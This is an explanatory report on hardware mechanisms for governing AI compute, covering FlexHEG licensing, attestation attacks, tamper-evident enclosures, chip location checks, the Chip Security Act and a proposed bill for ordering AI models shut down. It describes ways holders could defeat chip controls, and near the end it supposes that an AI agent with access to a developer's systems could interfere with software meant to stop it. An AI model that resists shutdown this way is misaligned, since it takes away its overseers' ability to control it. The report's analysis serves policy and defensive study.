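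In the simplest system, a single government would issue the licences. The United States, for example, could refuse licences for smuggled chips. But a legitimate foreign buyer would then need American approval every few weeks for as long as it used the chips, and many governments would object to that.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are meant to let several governments share control. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block everything that goes in or out. Its firmware could require a licence or enforce more specific rules. To enforce a limit on training, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that every intermediate result carry a signed record of the operations that produced it. These records would expose the developer in the earlier example who split one large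 run into three.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that new firmware should need signatures from a set number of authorised parties. It also suggested that chips stop working unless they receive an update about every three months, which would force owners to accept new rules.

The number of signatures required determines who can stop a chip. Suppose three governments each have a key:

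| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop the chip | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence | Keys an attacker must destroy to stop all the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any one** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Any two** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All three** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A rule that protects against theft therefore makes it easier to stop chips by accident or under pressure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Disabling anyone's chips would then require all of those states to agree. This might work against smugglers or terrorists, but it wouldn't bind the states themselves, since each could license its own chips forever.

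Aarne and Petrie focus on a system in which every major power or bloc has to sign any change to the rules. No government could then impose rules on the others for political advantage, but the signatory least worried about a risk could block any response to it.

Majority voting would make changes easier, but a coalition could target one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only that state uses. If there were ten votes and a new rule needed seven, a state would need four votes to block the rule on its own. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

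### Stolen keys, false alarms and hostage-taking

Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes keeping keys in specialised security hardware, requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

Recovering from the theft of a private licence-signing key would be difficult. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it, so the affected batch would accept forged licences for as long as the chips lasted. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could issue an update with a new public key, but an owner with forged licences would have no reason to install it. A thief could also target the manufacturer's firmware key and use it to sign firmware with no licence check.

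Security measures can also shut down a chip by mistake. Petrie suggests that a chip compare several meters and discard its allowance if their readings don't match, and that security blocks reset themselves if they detect a voltage disturbance. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about three a day, and in many training runs all the other chips would have to wait. Petrie and Aarne make it a design goal to keep false alarms rare. Losing the signing keys would be worse because it could disable every chip. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

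FlexHEG's designers propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights, to limit the damage from any shutdown. A chip whose licence or firmware had expired could still do any computing in a small cluster, or run specific programs that authorities had permanently approved. A hospital could keep using an approved model to read X-rays. But nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might be permanent. The authorities also couldn't withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous.

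A signatory could also use expiry to put pressure on the others. If every government has to sign each update and the old firmware expires after three months, one government can threaten to let all the chips stop unless it gets what it wants. The threat would be worse if that government had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because only its rivals would lose computing power.

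Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority, or even a single signatory, extend the current firmware when governments can't agree on a new version. If a majority were needed, any two of three signatories could still force concessions from the third by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres. Attestation could show which version a chip was running, but the government could claim that the chips still under the old rules had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices holding the signing keys could refuse to sign conflicting updates, and leave the details to further research.

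They also conclude that an agreement might be more stable if the chips only reported how they were used, without enforcing any rules. If one country broke such an agreement, the others could immediately do the same. If the chips enforced the rules, the other countries would first have to find a way to unlock their own, which would give the cheater more time to build a lead.

### How close these designs are to working

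Ansari rated hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale in April 2026. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
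|---|---|
| **Legal reporting of large training runs** | Currently deployable |
| **Remote attestation with existing commercial enclaves** | Near-term |
| **Counting operations on the chip** | Requires R&D |
| **Embedded off-switches** | Requires R&D |
| **Licences that the hardware enforces** | Requires R&D |
| **Verification with FlexHEGs** | Requires R&D |
| **Remote slowing or disabling** | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
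| **Joint approval of training runs by several parties** | Speculative |

The political rating reflects Ansari's expectation that many states would reject a system that let someone else disable their chips.

Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work had started when they published in April 2025, the new chips would replace older ones for that purpose between about the beginning of 2029 and early 2033. They had hoped to have FlexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning, so they also considered adding parts to existing chips. The network card could be replaced, for example, because it already handles data entering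 and leaving the machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing offline licensing in parallel with FlexHEGs, to reduce risks sooner.

A few prototypes of related devices exist. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a FlexHEG proof of concept from ordinary components for under $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use from outside.

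*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working licence check, a gate built on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). The main processor can start work on an AI accelerator in the same chip only through this gate. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its instructions and giving it a number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts it only if its number is higher than the last, and then passes the instructions directly to the accelerator. In tests on the work of a small language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or repeated.

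If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would run out of work, as with a deadman's switch. But the board has to approve each small calculation separately, which adds about ten microseconds each time. One pass through the model takes 210 of these calculations, so the added delay is about 2.1 milliseconds per pass.

El-Hadedy designed the gate to protect an accelerator from faulty or hostile software, not physical attacks. Resetting the chip's logic erases the gate's key and its record of used approvals, after which someone could load a different key. The gate is therefore secure only if attackers cannot reset the logic, which is impossible to ensure if the attacker owns the machine.

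## When the party under the rules holds the machine

Like El-Hadedy's gate, commercial enclaves depend on who can touch the machine. Chip makers design them for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the servers. An attacker can take over a server's software through a network but must enter the building to reach the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention the usual obstacles, such as restricted entry and vetted technicians.

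A custodian that leases a model to a borrower with its own servers can't count on those obstacles, because the borrower decides who enters the building. A government that wants to enforce a licence on exported chips can't count on them either.

| | Rented cloud enclave | Model leased to a borrower with its own servers | Exported chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the machine** | The cloud company | The borrower | The buyer |
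| **Who might attack it** | Hackers and dishonest employees | The borrower | The buyer |
| **What a successful attacker gains** | Customers' data | A copy of the weights | Unlimited use of the chip |
| **What the holder risks** | Its reputation and its customers | The lease, and perhaps a lawsuit | Future shipments, if it expects any |

A cloud company has good commercial reasons to protect its customers' enclaves. In the other two cases, the party with the best access to the hardware also has the most to gain from breaking it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much past work on chip security has protected users from other people, whereas usage rules make the user a possible attacker.

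### What the chip makers exclude

Intel, AMD and Nvidia acknowledge this limit. Intel (2025) states that the memory encryption behind its server enclaves offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access. The encryption does not stop that person from altering the memory's contents or restoring old contents. Intel had already published this limit in 2021. AMD also excludes physical attacks from the threat model (the set of attacks a product is designed to resist) of its confidential virtual machines.

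Nvidia promises a little more. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs should withstand "basic" physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between the CPU and the GPU with a commercial analyser. They exclude "sophisticated" ones. They also leave the protection of data in the CPU's memory to the CPU's maker, so the whole enclave is no stronger against physical attacks than its Intel or AMD processor.

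SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025 academics with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 obtained keys that let unprotected machines pass Intel's and Nvidia's attestation. A custodian checking such a machine's report would find a valid certificate and the right measurements, and would release the key to the weights. A regulator could accept a false record of a training run in the same way.

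The finding, known as TEE.fail, matters much less to a cloud customer whose provider controls access to the servers. But a borrower that has a valuable model in its own building can easily afford the $1,000 attack.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. SecurityWeek's report includes no response from Nvidia. The replies are consistent with what Intel and AMD had promised their customers, but anyone who uses these enclaves to constrain the machine's holder is relying on a protection that the makers don't offer.

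Newer processors are still vulnerable. Two attacks published earlier worked on third-generation Xeons, the generation that ran AIGovTool. Intel said that a memory-checking mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors could give extra protection against one of these attacks, but it lists both generations among those that TEE.fail affects. Intel (2026) describes a mode of this kind, which stores a 28-bit check value for each small block of memory, and notes that not all its chips support it for every type of memory.

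Chipmakers sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates to counter a different attack that required physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But firmware can fix only some weaknesses in chips already sold. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks use neither company's CPUs, but Nvidia hasn't explained how it protects the racks' memory.

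### How much the holder fears discovery

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker would spend and how much it would mind getting caught. The table gives a hypothetical example of each.

| Setting | The holder's attitude | Example | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimally adversarial** | Spends little and is very anxious to avoid discovery | A European cloud company that has to report large training runs | Verified boot, signed firmware and attestation, much as on current chips |
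| **Covertly adversarial** | Spends heavily but wants to hide it | A state that secretly breaks a treaty limiting training | Tamper-evident hardware and inspections |
| **Openly adversarial** | Spends very heavily and doesn't care who knows | A buyer of smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors | Tamper-resistant hardware that disables itself when someone breaks in |

CNAS gives the export of controlled chips to China as an example of a more adversarial environment, but how adversarial the setting is also depends on the company. A Chinese company that imports chips legally and wants another shipment next year has a reason to hide any tampering, while one that bought smuggled chips has no such shipment to lose.

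Ansari instead sorts attackers by capability into companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software faults, which current security features can in principle handle. States can cut open chips and edit their circuits. The same attacker can rank high under one way of sorting and low under the other. A state has the best laboratories but may care a great deal about its standing in a treaty, while a criminal group has worse equipment and less to lose.

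### Seals, lists, enclosures and separate keys

A tamper-evident casing doesn't prevent tampering, but it shows marks that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply. CNAS thinks this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The inspectors would also need a register of the site's chips, because otherwise the holder could remove any with damaged casings before a visit.

A custodian can also choose who holds the machine. Intel notes that the owner of a group of servers can use the servers' certificates to show which ones it controls. The custodian could then accept attestation only from servers that a trusted data centre had put on an approved list, so a key stolen from any other server would be useless. But if the borrower insists on keeping the server in its own building, listing it doesn't stop the borrower from opening it. (The next section covers laws that would make chips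 prove their location.)

When the party under the rules holds the machine, the custodian needs a tamper-resistant enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues use "tamper-resistant" for protection that is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, and "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat. The enclosures they describe detect a break-in with a fine electrical mesh or with radio waves whose reflections change when someone opens the case. The hardware could respond by deleting its keys, blowing fuses or physically destroying the chip. Some commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering.

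AI chips are harder to enclose than those modules. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other small devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let the heat out. The enclosure also keeps technicians from reaching faulty parts, and it would have to cover the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU.

Sensors need electricity, so an attacker might wait until the machine is unplugged or in transit. One proposed enclosure avoids this problem because the chip measures tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure's material and computes the key from them. Cutting into the material changes the variations, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key, even if the power was off at the time.

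Makers can also limit what a thief gains from one successful attack. Each Nvidia GPU has its own private key, so someone who extracted one key could imitate only that GPU. Nvidia could revoke the GPU's certificate, but it would first have to learn of the theft. The forged signatures would look genuine, although a verifier might become suspicious if the same GPU appeared to be working in two data centres at once. Nertney adds that a verifier at an air-gapped site may have an out-of-date list of revoked certificates.

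These measures work best together because, as O'Gara and colleagues warn, some tools for attacking chips are getting cheaper and easier to obtain. An enclosure too expensive to defeat when the chip is new may be affordable to defeat later. They expect regular replacement to help, because AI chips last only about three years and makers can fix known weaknesses in the next generation.

### Is tamper evidence enough?

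Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules needn't be tamper-proof. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the hardware has to cost more than complying with the rules. For states, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ansari reasons that even a state would find it uneconomic to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time.

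This argument is fairly strong for limits on training. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes more than 2,000 B200s for 90 days, by the estimate in the section on training costs. Suppose a state has 10,000 registered chips and alters 2,000 of them so that they don't record such a run. An inspector who examined 20 chips at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

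However, the inspector has to visit often enough. If visits are 180 days apart, the state could alter the chips after one visit and finish the run well before the next. The inspector would find the damage, but the model would already exist. The calculation also assumes that each chip needs separate physical work. If the state found a flaw in the firmware, it could alter all 2,000 chips with the same file and leave every casing intact. If the chips shared a signing key, opening one of them might let the state forge reports for the rest.

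Inspections are much less suited to protecting secret weights. The borrower needs to break into only one machine, and if that machine holds one of the 10,000 chips, a random check of 20 chips would have a 0.2% chance of including it. Inspecting every machine would only tell the custodian sooner that it had lost the weights. By then the borrower could have copied them to any number of other machines, where the model off-switch would have no effect.

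Ansari acknowledges that people can copy weights, unlike nuclear material, and cites research suggesting that the size of the largest models, which can reach terabytes, may make copying somewhat easier to notice. The size helps against a thief who has to send the file over a network that the custodian watches, but not against a borrower with a disk in the same room.

Fear of discovery could still deter some borrowers. A bank might not risk a lawsuit and its reputation for a model that will be outdated in a year. But an intelligence agency in the same country might still go after the model, and the bank may not be able to keep the agency away from the machine.

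Inspection also depends on consent. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the agreement of member states and can't disable a nuclear facility remotely. If a state expels the inspectors, a tamper-evident casing no longer constrains it. The setting is then openly rather than covertly adversarial, and the state still has the same chips. A treaty that relies on tamper evidence therefore needs a plan for chips already in the country when a government withdraws.

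Inspectors also can't examine chips they don't know about. A smuggled chip looks like any other electronic part and, unlike nuclear material, doesn't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. States could also tamper with chips before anyone seals them. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip in a production run and leave no mark on the casings. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such changes are getting harder to find as chips grow more complex.

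Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, which is reasonable for visits to known data centres. Searching for hidden circuits is harder. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware. They say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

For now, if a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, it is safer for the custodian to keep the machine in a data centre it trusts and let the borrower use the model over a network than to send the machine to the borrower's building. However, the borrower then loses much of the independence it may want from a lease. An enclosure strong enough to provide both safety and independence could take several years to develop, according to the FlexHEG designers whom Ansari quotes.

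## Governments, Nvidia and remote disabling

Buyers of exported chips may distrust the chipmaker as much as its government distrusts them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track or remotely shut down the H20, a data-centre GPU for Chinese customers.

According to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, the regulator gave two reasons: some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interprets the first as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bill that had been before Congress since May. The regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security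 and personal information.

Neither reason shows that the H20 had these functions. The bill concerns future exports, whereas the H20 was already on sale, and a company can master a technology without building it into every product. The claim that the technology is mature is also doubtful, since Ansari still rated remote disabling as needing research and development in April 2026.

Nvidia denied the allegation at once. Fortune (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. China would find this claim hard to check. When Gu and colleagues studied an H100, a chip of the same generation as the H20, they could not tell what most of its settings did. Chinese engineers might see more with better equipment, but failing to find a switch would not prove that there isn't one.

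### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* goes beyond the denial and argues that nobody should build such controls. It points out that Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. It calls kill switches a gift to hackers, because one control that can stop many machines is a single point of failure. It also warns that kill switches would damage foreign buyers' trust in American technology.

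The danger to scanners and cars is a weaker argument against rules, such as the Chip Security Act, that cover only data-centre chips. The argument about hackers applies to any chip off-switch. A licence that the buyer agrees to in the sales contract would not be a secret backdoor, but someone could still steal or destroy the keys that sign it (see the section on chip licences).

Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and users control them, whereas a kill switch in a GPU would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Activation Lock fits this distinction, because the phone's owner decides whether to turn it on. Nvidia's own mining limiter fits less well, because buyers did not choose it, although nobody could trigger it remotely.

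Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993, as a precedent. The National Security Agency designed it with key escrow, meaning that the government would keep copies of the keys so that it could decrypt users' communications. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

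The Clipper chip's best-known flaw let users keep its encryption while defeating the government's access, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in 1994. Clipper is therefore a precedent for two problems with chip controls. Buyers may refuse a product they distrust, and those who buy it may find a way around the control.

Unlike Clipper's escrowed keys, a chip licence doesn't let the government read anything, so a thief who stole the signing key could run unlicensed chips but could not decrypt the owner's data. But losing the keys that sign licences could stop every chip that needs one, whereas the phones would have kept working if Clipper's escrowed keys had been lost.

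### From location checks to a choice of mechanisms

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Export licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

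Supporters want to stop smuggling. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips won't reach the Chinese military. The advocacy group FDD Action argues in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), that smuggled chips power Chinese companies' AI models. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive told senators in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

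According to the bill, better detection of smuggling could also allow looser export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Nvidia fears that controls built into chips will drive buyers away, but a government that can check where chips go has less reason to block sales. Which effect is larger probably depends on the buyer. A Gulf state that would otherwise get no chips might accept tracking, while a buyer with a good Chinese alternative might not.

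On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. It no longer insists on electronic location checks. The Commerce Department can choose from a list of mechanisms, shown here for an imaginary data centre in Malaysia:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
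|---|---|---|
| **On-site audit** | Inspectors visit and count the chips | The operator may know the date in advance |
| **Company attestation** | A trusted company that controls the chips certifies that none are missing | The government relies on the company's honesty and records |
| **Location signal** | Each chip answers a message from a server in a known place | A chip that is offline can't answer |

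The list also allows any other method that the department thinks can show with confidence that a chip has not been diverted. "Attestation" here means a company's statement, not the signed hardware report it means elsewhere in this subject. An American cloud company with its own data centre abroad could probably comply without changing its chips.

The House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered another revision in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the deadlines in the March version with those of May 2025. Rehman has no legal background, but the differences are plain from the wording. Adding the June amendment gives this picture:

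| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips need a security mechanism** | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| **Reports of diversion or tampering** | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | The rule may require them |
| **First study of stronger mechanisms** | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
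| **If the department finds stronger mechanisms appropriate** | It must require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years |

If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, the department would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by 29 July 2027, propose rules by 27 September and have final rules in force by the end of the year. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. By then, many of the chips that people are smuggling today would be obsolete.

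Rehman also objects that the audits are merely "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can bring diverted chips back for the visit or move evidence elsewhere. Random or short-notice visits would make this harder but cost more, and the government does not seem to be planning a large inspectorate. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would add about $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress approves the money. That would not pay for many trips to foreign data centres, so companies would presumably do most of the checking.

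### Tracking without an off-switch

The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect diverted chips. It would not require any power to disable them.

The May 2025 bill came closest, by ordering a study of several further methods, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Commerce Department had then judged such a method appropriate, the department would have had to require it. A chip off-switch could therefore have become mandatory about three years after the bill's passage, without another vote in Congress.

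The June 2026 amendment drops that item from the study. It also specifies that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a device stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, either.

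Under this wording, the Act neither requires nor bans a kill switch, and the amendment leaves the department's other powers under export law unchanged. This would give a Chinese buyer worried about remote shutdown some reassurance, but it does not bind a future government.

The Chip Security Act moved quickly at the end of 2026, as Congress investigated Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting chips to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support on 3 December. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, lists the act and two other chip export bills among the defence bill's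 contents.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes this part of the bill as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It reported on 8 December that the House could vote that week, and that the Senate would then have to vote. The final terms may differ from those of June. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so the tracking rules had a good chance of becoming law.

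### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Of the mechanisms on the list, the location signal relies most on the chip itself. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows and trusts, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

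The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of reply time adds at most 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and a chip is allowed to operate at a data centre in southern Malaysia. The verifier is checking whether the chip is instead on Hainan, a Chinese island nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from Hainan would take at least 13 milliseconds.

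| Reply time | The chip is at most | Could it be on Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| **2 milliseconds** | 300 km away | No |
| **4 milliseconds** | 600 km away | No |
| **15 milliseconds** | 2,250 km away | Yes |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a 4-millisecond reply over fibre would put the chip within 400 kilometres. A careful verifier would still use the 600-kilometre limit, because a smuggler might have a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

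The holder can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A chip on Hainan therefore can't appear to be in Malaysia, even if its owner uses a virtual private network to give it a Malaysian internet address. A server in Malaysia that answered for the chip would need the chip's signature. To get it, the server would have to forward the nonce to Hainan and wait for the reply, so the 13-millisecond delay would remain.

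A chip can fail this check even when it is where its owner says it is. If a congested network delays the Malaysian chip's reply to 15 milliseconds, the server can't rule out that the chip is in Hainan. Signing the reply also takes time. If it took 10 milliseconds, a reply that would otherwise arrive after 4 milliseconds would arrive after 14, and the maximum distance would rise from 600 to 2,100 kilometres. The server could subtract the 10 milliseconds only if its operator knew that the chip couldn't sign any faster.

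A slow reply means that the check failed to confirm the chip's location, which is not evidence of smuggling. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 0.1% failed a check, they would have 1,000 cases to explain. Repeating the check when network traffic is lighter, or from a closer landmark, should resolve most of them.

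A smuggler has two better options than faking the delay. One is to extract the chip's private key and put it in an ordinary server in Malaysia, which could then reply on time while the chip worked in China. This requires a physical attack like those described in the previous section. The other is to keep the chip offline. The exporter would notice that the chip had stopped responding and might refuse that customer's next order, but the chip would keep working unless it needed a current licence to run.

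Location checks also don't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent time on the Malaysian chip over the internet, and the chip would still pass every check. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December defence bill deals with this separately by having the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

### What Nvidia has acknowledged it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

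Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

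Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia's H100 already has a private key and can sign a nonce, which is most of what a chip needs to provide a location signal. The system would also need a network of landmark servers and software to run the checks. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that lawmakers had said since the bill's introduction that the technology existed, but that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this.

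The industry association may also have been partly right. Nvidia's ability to send and time the signals would not prove that the system works against smugglers, across many countries' networks and for every company's chips. The association also represents firms with less experience of attestation than Nvidia. But the March version of the bill let the Commerce Department accept audits or company statements, so the bill could still have worked if location signals had failed technically.

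In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across several data centres. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026).

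It is unclear how much a monitoring tool for customers can do against a dishonest customer. An honest company with 10,000 chips could use it to notice that 50 had disappeared or were reporting from another country. A smuggler who controlled the servers would presumably not install the software unless Nvidia required it as a condition of sale or support. Even then, the only warning would be that the chips had failed to report.

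Huang also argued in his testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone, and he offered to share information with the government. This is compatible with Nvidia's position in 2025, when it welcomed monitoring software that users know about and consent to. The company has not withdrawn its objection to kill switches.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Depending on how Foster defines "connect", this could be a true chip licence or only a condition for joining a network. Either would revive and strengthen the Chinese regulator's complaint, because refusing the licence would limit what a foreign buyer could do with hardware it had paid for.

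### Ordering a model to stop

A separate bipartisan bill, proposed in July 2026, is about models instead of chips. According to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to throttle a model or shut it down. The bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train, and it exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

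The two bills put the duty on different parties. The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal where chips have gone after a company exports them. The July bill would bind the developer of a model, which often controls the servers that run it. If the test is simply whether the model stops, a developer could often comply without any special hardware:

| Where the model runs | Could the developer stop it from its own servers? |
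|---|---|
| **On servers the developer owns or rents** | Yes, by stopping the programs or refusing requests |
| **On a customer's server that needs regular permission** | Yes, once the current permission runs out |
| **On a customer's air-gapped server** | Only if the model's permission expires; otherwise someone has to visit |
| **Anywhere, from stolen or freely downloadable weights** | No |

Throttling is just as simple in the first case. A service that answers 1,000 requests a second could accept 100 and reject the rest. Companies already have software that limits requests during busy periods.

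Google's connected version of Gemini, which has a 30-minute limit, is an example of the second case. A developer that sells air-gapped servers would have to give up that business, add an expiry date, or accept that it could not comply quickly.

Reaching the copies in the last row would require a chip off-switch, and if anyone can download the model, that would mean restricting a large share of the world's AI chips.

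A developer's own servers may also be a poor place for the switch if the aim is to contain the model itself, because an AI agent with access to the company's systems might interfere with the software meant to stop it. This risk is the argument for a hardware switch like Forzani's. Cutting the power to a data centre would also work, but it would shut down everything else running there.

Hardware might be more useful for checking compliance with the order than for carrying it out. Officials could easily see that a public service had gone offline, but not whether the developer was still running the same model internally. Attestation reports would settle this only if they covered every chip the developer had. A fine of $20 million a day encourages companies to obey the order, but a company that kept running the model would also have reason to hide it.

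Foreign customers would have no say in such an order. A German bank that used an American model over the internet would lose access as soon as the developer complied, even if none of the bank's own chips had a kill switch. China's complaint about the H20 concerned hardware, but a country that relies on models hosted abroad can be cut off remotely without any change to a chip.
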